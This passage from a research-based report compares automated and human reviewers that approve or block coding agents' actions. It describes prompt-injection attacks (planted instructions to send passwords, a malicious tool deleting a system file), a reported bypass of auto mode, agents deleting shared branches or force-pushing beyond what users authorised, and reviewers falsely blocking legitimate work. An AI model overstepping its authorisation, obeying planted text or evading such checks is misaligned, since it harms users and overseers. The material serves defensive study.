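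The slower stage therefore cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the fast stage had flagged, but also about 11% of the over-eager ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of a false block. Under the invented values used earlier, one action in 1,000 is harmful and causes an unrecoverable loss of $200, so the extra misses cost about 2 cents per action. The slower stage prevents about 8 false blocks per 100 actions, so it saves money if each false block costs more than about 26 cents, leaving aside the cost of running it.

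A single false block in auto mode may do less harm than that. As in Codex, the executor can look for a safer way to continue, and it usually finds one. But after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and the user has to approve actions by hand. If false blocks came at a steady 8.5%, a session would reach 20 of them after about 235 actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

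The session-wide count is also stricter than Codex's limit of ten refusals in the last 50 reviews, because an executor cannot avoid it by spacing out its attempts. In the March version, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit. Anthropic has since changed this, and the run now continues without the refused action. This lets the rest of the job proceed, but it also lets the executor keep trying.

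The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it represents only about nine of the 52 actions, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set was small because each case required a real agent to attempt something dangerous and a person to notice and label it. Actions that nobody noticed are missing, and those may be harder for a reviewer to catch too. Anthropic also tuned the fast stage on this set, so that stage's 6.6% miss rate may be optimistic. OpenAI measured its 90.3% recall for Codex on invented actions, so that figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 83%, which comes from real ones.

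Anthropic recommends auto mode as a replacement for running with no checks, but advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems. It has also put more engineering effort into containment, such as sandboxes and network limits, reasoning that any probabilistic defence will miss something.

### What the reviewer cannot read

Anthropic removes the executor's prose because an executor can argue for its own mistakes. It might write that a folder is "definitely" its own, or that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier, and a reviewer that reads this may accept it. Anthropic also removes the short descriptions that accompany tool calls. The executor still writes the tool calls themselves, so a misleading comment inside a script could presumably reach the reviewer.

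The reviewer doesn't see tool results either, in this case because most prompt injections arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent tries to follow it. The reviewer never reads the file. It sees only that the user asked for something else and that the agent is about to send passwords to a stranger, which is enough reason to refuse.

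The executor does read the file, so Anthropic added a second defence, a separate detector that scans each tool result first and attaches a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control. An injection has to get past the detector, make the executor follow it, and lead to an action that the reviewer approves without having read the injected text. This design is closer to the two-key principle than one in which the reviewer reads the same planted text as the executor.

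Anthropic also varied how much the reviewer could read. When it added both the executor's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on the over-eager actions. When it removed the user's messages and left only tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had clearly requested. Anthropic published no figures for these comparisons, and because it added messages and results together, it is unclear which of them made performance worse.

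This restriction can hide information the reviewer needs. If the user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job `abc123`, the reviewer cannot tell whether that ID came from a search of the user's jobs, belongs to a colleague's job, or is made up. Similarly, the reviewer can judge `python cleanup.py` if the agent wrote the script earlier in the session, because the script's text is in that earlier tool call. If the script was already in the folder, the reviewer sees only its name, whereas some other products let the reviewer open the file.

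Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured how many wrongful job cancellations a reviewer misses when it cannot read tool results. They tested nine models using the procedure of Qwen Code's reviewer, which is similar to Claude Code's. Each request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, but the commands contained only job numbers. The reviewers missed 60% of the wrongful cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. The test included no injected text, so it did not measure the protection a reviewer gains by not reading tool results.

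### A vague request read as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on a server. In other cases, it treated one approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

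An incident from Anthropic's log shows how narrow the judgement can be. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project that can exist on the programmer's computer, on a shared server or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the ones it considered old, and issued a command to delete them.

In auto mode, that deletion would go to the reviewer, which would see the request and the commands but not the list of branches, their owners or the dates of their last changes. The fast stage should flag the command because it deletes shared work. The slower stage then has to decide whether the user authorised it. Under Anthropic's rules, anything the executor chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The user did not mention the server and may have meant only the local copies,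 so the reviewer should refuse.

A reviewer that misses this case might reason that the command deletes remote branches, that the user asked for old branches to be deleted, and that the user therefore authorised the command. The first two steps are correct, but the third mistakenly treats agreement with the goal as agreement to this way of reaching it.

The user can approve the deletion by replying, "Delete `fix-login` and `old-search` from the server." Anthropic now requires an approval to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is too general because it does not name the branch.

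Yang and colleagues tested this kind of judgement in November 2026, using the 128 requests from Ji and colleagues' benchmark. Claude Code's reviewer, by then Claude Sonnet 5, blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its verdicts also varied between runs. It approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions the first time, then 10 and 16 when the researchers submitted them twice more.

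Codex's reviewer, which does read tool outputs, approved 78 of its own agent's 84 out-of-scope actions. Across the three products in the study, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. For instance, the benchmark's answer key might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files, even though the request had not mentioned ownership. A reviewer cannot work out an unstated rule, and if it refuses every doubtful action, it will also refuse many that the user wanted.

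Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, giving the permitted owner, location and so on. For Claude Code's reviewer, misses on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and false blocks from 42% to 2%. The researchers took these sentences from the answer key, so they were more complete than users' instructions usually are.

A clear request helped the executor even more. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action, and Claude Code got the correct result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. The best remedy for a vague request may therefore be to ask the user a question before the work starts. However, auto mode encourages the executor to keep working without stopping to ask.

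### Work that one agent gives to another

Mistaken consent is a particular danger when an agent delegates. Claude Code's executor can give part of the job to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. In that conversation, the executor's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be.

Suppose the user again asks for a clean-up of old branches, and the executor tells a subagent, "Delete every branch on the server that nobody has changed for 90 days." The deletion would look authorised to a reviewer that saw only the subagent's conversation, because it follows that instruction. But the user never mentioned the server or the 90 days.

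Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction before the subagent starts, while the user's real request is still available for comparison, and it can refuse the delegation. Each of the subagent's actions then goes through the same checks as the executor's own.

The reviewer makes a final check when the subagent finishes, because a subagent with a legitimate task may have read a planted instruction while working. It examines everything the subagent did. If it finds a problem, the harness adds a warning to the subagent's report but still delivers it. The warning may stop the executor from acting on a corrupted report. But unlike the check at the start of delegation, which can block the work, this one comes too late to prevent harmful actions by the subagent, such as deleting a branch.

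### Facts from the harness

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from the 14th. The company based the decision partly on a study of paid testers. The announcement also described several changes to the reviewer.

Two of them supply facts the reviewer previously lacked. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code itself checks whether the project contains any and passes the answer to the reviewer. Before a push to a server, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since an upload that is routine for one destination can be a leak at another. The reviewer gets these specific answers without reading the tool results, which might contain an injection. This works only for questions that Anthropic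 anticipated. For example, a check for unsaved code would not show whether `scans-2021` held the only copy of somebody's tax records.

The reviewer also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads for a project, so a team can write a rule such as "never force-push" once for both the agent and the reviewer. Claude Code ignores auto-mode rules in a project's settings files because an attacker could use them to grant permissions. `CLAUDE.md` can come from the same project, so it may let an attacker address the reviewer directly.

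Another change requires the reviewer to block the most serious leaks, in which code or secrets would go to outsiders, even if the user asks for them. A user who still wants to send the material has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The block works only if the reviewer recognises the leak. For a firm limit, Anthropic tells users to set deny rules, which ordinary code applies before the reviewer is involved.

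A limit stated in conversation is weaker than either. If a user types "don't push", the reviewer treats this as a reason to block pushes, and it would treat a code freeze like the one Jason Lemkin declared on Replit as a reason to block changes. But the reviewer finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

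Apollo Research, a British AI safety start-up, tested the reviewer before and after a round of changes by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic did not report how the changes affected false blocks.

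### With and without a reviewer: the Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside security company, to test prompt injections against Claude Code and Codex. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused serious harm in real use, such as theft of private data or financial fraud. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

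| Executor | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

In Codex, successful attacks fell by 69%, from 137 to 42. The sandbox may account for some of that drop, because the test without a reviewer used Full Access mode, which also removes the sandbox. For the Claude models, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if auto mode had no effect, a test with two expected successes would have had none by chance about 14% of the time.

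A reviewer can only stop attacks that have already persuaded the executor:

attacks prevented = share that persuade the executor × share of those that the reviewer stops

The safeguards prevented about 13 in every 100 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, but even a perfect reviewer could have prevented only about one in 1,000 on the Claude models. This is because the Claude executors resisted nearly all the attacks themselves. These results are therefore little help in judging which company has the better reviewer.

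Even when the executor resists injections well, a reviewer adds delay and blocks some legitimate actions. In another part of their experiment, Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 244 AgentDojo cases that contained planted instructions. None of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action, so the reviewers had none to stop, but Claude Code's reviewer blocked about 12% of the authorised actions. With an executor this resistant to injections, a developer's main reason to use a reviewer is to stop over-eager actions, which can happen without an attacker.

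The comparison between the companies has other weaknesses besides Anthropic's payment. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own software, so it did not test the protections in OpenAI's or Anthropic's own browser extensions. It had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may be out of date. OpenAI's own tests used different attacks, but they do suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol was somewhat vulnerable. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content succeeded in those tests.

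The zero for Claude also has a margin of error. If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, its true rate would probably be below 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario are very similar, and counting each scenario only once raises that limit to about 4%.

A fixed set of attacks also doesn't represent someone who studies auto mode and looks for a way around it. About three weeks after Anthropic published the results, Willison (2026) reported in a blog post that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found such an attack. Rehberger said it beat auto mode with Opus 5 in 80% of attempts. In a few of those attempts, the executor detected the harmful code and tried to stop it, but the reviewer blocked the executor from doing so.

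## Reviewers that inspect files or system calls: Cursor and AgentBouncer

The command `python cleanup.py` does not show what the script will do, and Claude Code's reviewer cannot open the file to find out. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a project that requires tests before every commit (a saved version of the code), where a check on tool calls would miss a `git commit` inside a script. Cursor's reviewer can open the script before it runs, while a research system called AgentBouncer checks the program's requests to the operating system as it runs.

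### Opening the script first

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, released its own Auto-review feature on 29 May 2026, according to its *Run Modes* documentation. Calls on the user's list of trusted actions run immediately. Other shell commands run in a sandbox if they can work within its limits. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including any command that failed in the sandbox and that the executor tries to rerun outside it.

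The reviewer is a small model that can list folders and search and read files, but cannot change them. Given the command `python cleanup.py`, it can open the script, find the line that deletes `scans-2021`, and compare that with what the user asked for. Codex's reviewer rarely does this.

The executor waits for each verdict, so the reviewer needs to be fast. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a separate reviewing service would have added a network round trip before every reviewed call. Cursor therefore runs the reviewer in the same stream of requests as the executor, much like a subagent. The reviewer still takes time to open a file, because it runs on Cursor's servers and the file is on the user's machine.

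Cursor's engineers were surprised that models set to reason less were not always faster. A model that had trouble interpreting the policy or the command could take longer, generate more text and reach a worse answer. The engineers settled on a small model with enough reasoning to reach a clear decision. They currently use Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the fallback.

When the reviewer blocks a call, the executor gets an explanation and can try something else. The executor cannot overrule the block, but if it still judges the action reasonable, Cursor asks the user whether to allow it.

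### What Cursor measured

To test the reviewer, Cursor took the actions from about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, removed repeated common ones and labelled the remaining 6,122. Like OpenAI, it added invented cases, in which an agent might read secrets, change production data or follow planted instructions. Whenever the engineers changed the categories of behaviour the reviewer should recognise, they had to relabel or rebuild the test set.

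Gomes and McPeak published no results from these tests, so Cursor's miss rate and false-block rate are unknown. They reported that the reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode are interrupted at least once. They take this as a sign that the executor can usually find a safer way to continue.

We can't tell from the two percentages whether the executor resolves most blocks without the user, unless we also know how many actions are reviewed per chat. Suppose blocks are independent. With two reviewed actions per chat, about 8% of chats would contain a block, and nearly all of those would have to interrupt the user to reach 7%. With 20, about 56% would contain a block, and the executor would be resolving most of them without the user.

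In its launch notice, *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor warns that the reviewer can wrongly allow or block actions and tells users not to treat it as "a security boundary".

### Different verdicts on the same case

Cursor's engineers also ran the same cases repeatedly to look for inconsistent decisions, which they call flapping. If the reviewer allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, for example, they usually found that the policy or prompt was too vague, and they tightened it.

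Flapping, where a reviewer gives different verdicts on the same command, matters because an executor can retry a command after the reviewer blocks it. Ten test runs can miss infrequent flapping. If a reviewer allows a harmful command 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that it will block the command in all ten runs.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) measured the problem in models that judged recorded agent runs against a written safety policy. Even with the models' temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, the verdicts differed in between 0.7% and 6.8% of pairs of identical reruns, depending on the model.

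Weng and colleagues then reworded the policy and had three people confirm that its meaning had not changed. Moving the exceptions into a section at the front raised the share of verdicts that changed by a further 6.4 to 9.1 percentage points in three of the four small models. This complicates Cursor's remedy, because an edit that settles one vague case may change verdicts on others. A developer therefore needs to rerun the whole test set after each edit. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes from rewording, but 6.3% of its identical reruns still disagreed.

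Unstable verdicts tend to cluster in close cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had models compare each pair of chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped 4.9% of the time overall, but around 40% of the time on items where its verdict changed at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5, Cursor's fallback, flipped 0.13% of the time and was also the most consistent model in Weng and colleagues' test. However, Ayyagari's task did not involve safety, and consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

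### What the file does not contain

A reviewer can catch harmful behaviour by reading a script only if the script itself contains that behaviour. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes scripts that look harmless to a reviewer but download a package when they run. An attacker can publish a malicious version of that package after the review. Cursor's reviewer reads the script just before it runs, which leaves an attacker less time to do this, but the package may not be on the machine yet when the reviewer checks.

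A compiled program is also hard to judge by reading, and running it on copies of the user's files can still affect the real workspace. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that suspected a program that came with a set of file-renaming instructions, so it tested the program on copied files in a folder it called a "sandbox". The program still left ten junk files in the real workspace, because the agent had changed which files the program received but not where it could write.

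Opening files also exposes the reviewer to text that an attacker may have written. For example, an attacker could write in a `cleanup.py` comment that the user has already approved the deletion. Anthropic keeps tool results from its reviewer because of this kind of risk. Cursor's reviewer also accepts plain-English instructions from a file in the project folder. That file carries the same risk as Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md`.

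### Deciding on each request as the program makes it

To open a file, delete one or start another program, a program must send the operating system a request, known as a system call. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) puts its reviewer at this point.

In one of their tests, an attacker supplies a tool called `validate_patch`. It checks a patch as advertised, but also deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds group passwords. AgentBouncer handles the call as follows:

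1. The harness gives AgentBouncer the user's task, the tool call and the executor's stated reason for it, then starts the tool.
2. When the tool makes a system call, Linux pauses it and passes the request to AgentBouncer.
3. AgentBouncer looks for a matching decision from earlier in the run. It also checks a fixed list of 60 kinds of permitted request, such as running standard system programs.
4. If nothing matches, a model judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It refuses unsafe requests. The less necessary a request seems, the surer the model must be that it is safe.
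5. An approved request goes ahead. A refused one returns a permission error, and the tool continues if it can. The harness then tells the executor what AgentBouncer refused.

In the test, the model refused the deletion, the tool finished checking the patch, and the executor completed its task. Internet traffic goes separately through a proxy, a program that relays web requests. A system call reveals only the server's numerical address, so the proxy shows the model the full address and contents of each request.

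Joos and Pradel combined 85 malicious goals with four ways of delivering them: instructions planted in the task, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and a project whose tests launch the attack. During the attacks, the executor was fixing bugs from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.6 Luna was both executor and reviewer. The table compares AgentBouncer with some of the other defences they tested.

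| Defence | What it judges | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tool calls that failed because of it | Bugs fixed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | None | 71.5% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.5% | 1.0% | 67.1% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Tool calls, for safety | 11.5% | 71.6% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.8% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
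| AgentBouncer without its model | System calls, against the fixed list | 0% | 13.9% | 8.2% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.6% | 0.25% | 72.9% |

Drift stopped none of the attacks that came through malicious tools or projects, because nothing in the tool calls looked wrong. AgentSentinel monitors what programs do, but it kills a program only after judging an event that has already happened. Of the 340 attacks, 24 did their full damage before AgentSentinel killed the program. For example, its reviewer correctly flagged the deletion of `/etc/gshadow`, but the file was already gone.

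AgentBouncer refused at least one request in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but few of those calls failed. In the attack runs, 79% of these false blocks involved a file that commands such as `ls` open to look up users' names. If the command cannot open the file, it prints ID numbers instead.

A typical task produced 28,167 decisions, and about eight needed the model. At 3.3 seconds each, sending every request to the model would have taken more than 25 hours. With the shortcuts, the average task took 108 seconds, compared with 60 without the reviewer, and cost 38% more. The model's verdicts account for about half of the added time. Much of the rest probably comes from passing thousands of routine requests out of the operating system's core, the kernel, to a separate program. ActPlane avoids that step by enforcing fixed rules inside the kernel, and it slowed agents by only 1.9%.

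The shortcuts reuse earlier approvals, which the principle of complete mediation discourages. After approving one request, the model can extend the approval to a whole folder. This let through two of the 36 successful attacks. In one, the model approved a harmless read and extended the approval to everything under `/sys`, where Linux keeps hardware and kernel settings.

### What a system call does not show

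Most of the other successful attacks were steps that were not clearly malicious, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Others succeeded because AgentBouncer tells its model that a program is trying to write to a file, but not what the program will write. AgentBouncer allowed five of 20 attempts to add malicious code to a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. Cursor's reviewer might have found that code in the script.

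All 340 attacks used planted instructions or code, so the results provide little evidence about over-eager actions. If the executor decides that `scans-2021` is clutter, the system calls to delete it fit both the user's request and the executor's stated reason, so AgentBouncer's model might approve them.

The interception may also have a weakness. Joos and Pradel's description of it matches a Linux feature whose manual page, *seccomp_unotify(2)*, warns developers not to use it for security decisions. An attacker may be able to change a request while it waits for approval, so that the reviewer approves one file and the program opens another. The test did not include this attack.

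*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Argus, a similar system that closes that gap by checking the kernel's own copy of the request. Argus holds risky operations until it has a verdict. With GPT-5.1 as the executor, it cut the attack success rate from 97.3% to 38.9%. It raised no false alarms with two of the four executors tested, but raised them in 27.9% of harmless runs with GLM-5.2. The attacks were different from Joos and Pradel's, so the figures do not show which system is better.

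### Refusing a whole script or part of it

A reviewer that reads the script before it runs approves or refuses the whole script. If it refuses, nothing has changed yet, and the executor can rewrite the script. But one bad line blocks all the useful ones, and an approved command runs outside the sandbox, as in Codex.

AgentBouncer can block the one bad request and let the rest of the program run, but the program may not handle the resulting error safely. Suppose `cleanup.py` packs the old files into an archive and then deletes the originals. If AgentBouncer blocks the write to the archive but allows the deletions, a script that doesn't stop at the error will delete the only copies. The 0.25% failure rate would not include that case, because Joos and Pradel counted a harmless call as failed only if it reported an error or timed out.

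Argus instead responds to a refusal by killing the program that made the request, along with anything that program started, and leaves the executor running. This would prevent the later deletions in `cleanup.py`, but it would not restore files the script had already deleted. KAIROS, which holds doubtful changes in a copy of the files, could discard those earlier deletions as well.

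## People and automated reviewers compared in the approval role

An automated reviewer with a miss rate of 10% or 17% is still an improvement if users approving actions by hand would have missed more. Anthropic published a direct comparison of the two in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study's software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

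The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after approving many of them. Some of the decline may instead occur because testers who click quickly reach their 50th prompt sooner. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue is not the main reason for the low overall figure.

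With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two points either way, so the study's design is a bigger concern. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who approved a destructive command may have judged the stakes correctly, and might read more closely at work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the result doesn't show whether one person in seven is reliably careful or everyone is careful about one time in seven. That difference matters to a company choosing someone to review commands on its production systems.

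The planted commands may also have favored auto mode, which checks for actions that don't match the user's request. A command swapped in from outside probably has little to do with that request. Over-eager actions are closer to it, and auto mode missed most of them in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, though nobody has tested people on the same tasks. Anthropic also did not report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in this study.

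Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify changing it. Willison accepted that approval fatigue is real, but pointed out that 11% of the commands still got through and asked for more independent confirmation. One independent experiment also found that people notice little. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants worked with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception.

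### What a second reviewer adds

A developer could use both a person and an automated reviewer. Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
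| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too. Testers refused 6 of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. If testers and auto mode had made independent errors, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 (13.6%). A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if every trial were independent. But Anthropic did not say how many different commands it used, and the evidence is weaker if auto mode missed the same few commands repeatedly.

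If either reviewer could block a command, the pair would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the 89.0% auto mode stopped alone. If their errors had been independent, the pair would have stopped 90.5%, so the overlap in their errors lowered the total by only about one percentage point. The person added little mainly because they missed so many commands. A second reviewer that caught half of auto mode's misses would have raised the total to 94.5%.

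These figures assume that either reviewer can veto a command, but many products let the person overrule the automated reviewer. If the testers had been able to do that and had made the same choices, the pair would have stopped only the 137 commands that both refused, or 13%. A warning from the automated reviewer might make people more careful, but an independent experiment suggests that the effect can be small.

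In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks. For another group, a model approved eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the tasks, to the person. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

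The model flagged ten actions, including every unrequested one, and people then approved 46% of the unrequested ones. Three of the ten were necessary, however. With people deciding, the agent completed 96.9% of its necessary actions, whereas it would have completed 73% if the model had blocked all ten.

Not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, an action nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Even excluding that call, the group with the screening model approved 40% of the unrequested actions it saw.

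### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 was about as bad as deleting rows from a production database. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, there was harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

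This comparison involves real projects, unlike the tester study, but users chose their own modes. Someone may keep manual approval because they work on production systems, where the same mistake does more damage than in a private experiment. Users in manual mode also may not have reviewed every command. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so part of the gap may come from commands that nobody reviewed in manual mode.

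Looking only at flagged sessions causes another problem, because the mode with the lower percentage of seriously harmful sessions could still have a larger number of them. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because agents in auto mode run for longer. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be 63, and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would be 72. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so its figures do not show which mode causes less harm per session.

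### What people read and what they skip

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove inattention. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different feature, without noticing any danger. Even so, the contrast suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. A plan appears once and describes the whole job in ordinary language, while permission prompts repeatedly interrupt the work to show commands such as `python3 setup.py`.

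That command is an example in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. New users fully auto-approve about 20% of their sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

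People who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its actions carefully before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference was not significant. The share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

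Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than others did for six of the seven types of action.

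These habits are self-reported, and the survey can't show what caused them. Approving a familiar command after a glance can be sensible. Some users may also have shifted their attention from approvals to monitoring, since 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. Monitoring works only if they can stop or undo the damage in time. Only 20% said they logged or audited the agent's actions.

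Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They found that how closely people check an agent's actions depends on how much they trust it, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. They warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. A product that turns repeated approvals into a permanent rule risks making this mistake.

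Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to restore attention. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 for the people who decided on everything. The group with standing rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while the people who decided on everything approved 40%. The comparison is imperfect because the third group's own rules determined which prompts they saw, and Yan recruited some of its members later.

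### Giving people more to go on

People can do much better when the prompt contains the right facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies harm that builds up over several steps. In one scenario, the user allows an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. A planted instruction gets the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it.

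Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
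| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step only reorganised the facts, and it may have had no effect on harmful approvals, since the interval for the difference included zero. This agrees with one finding in Wu's survey, that respondents who inspected line-by-line lists of changes also reported reviewing four types of action more closely.

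Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Reviewing requests was the volunteers' only task, and half of the requests were harmful. A developer in the middle of a project may see hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one, so the 24.2% is probably optimistic for ordinary work.

At 33 seconds each, careful review of all 500 actions in a long job would take about four and a half hours, while reviewing 36 of them would take 20 minutes. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour and a false block costs $10. Compared with the short description, the fullest prompt costs an extra 28 cents in time and 58 cents in false blocks per request, and it catches another 31 of every 100 harmful requests. The extra care pays for itself if a harmful action costs more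 than about $2,800, which damage to a company's production database could easily exceed but the loss of a scratch file would not.

### When to keep a person in the role

In its August announcement, Anthropic still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March, it had written that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action. The 13.6% figure describes a typical tester clicking through prompts, and is weak evidence about an engineer who has set aside time to check one database change.

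A person may also know things that nobody has told the agent. Most of the out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues studied broke unstated rules. The owner of `scans-2021` knows whether there is another copy and what "old" was supposed to mean.

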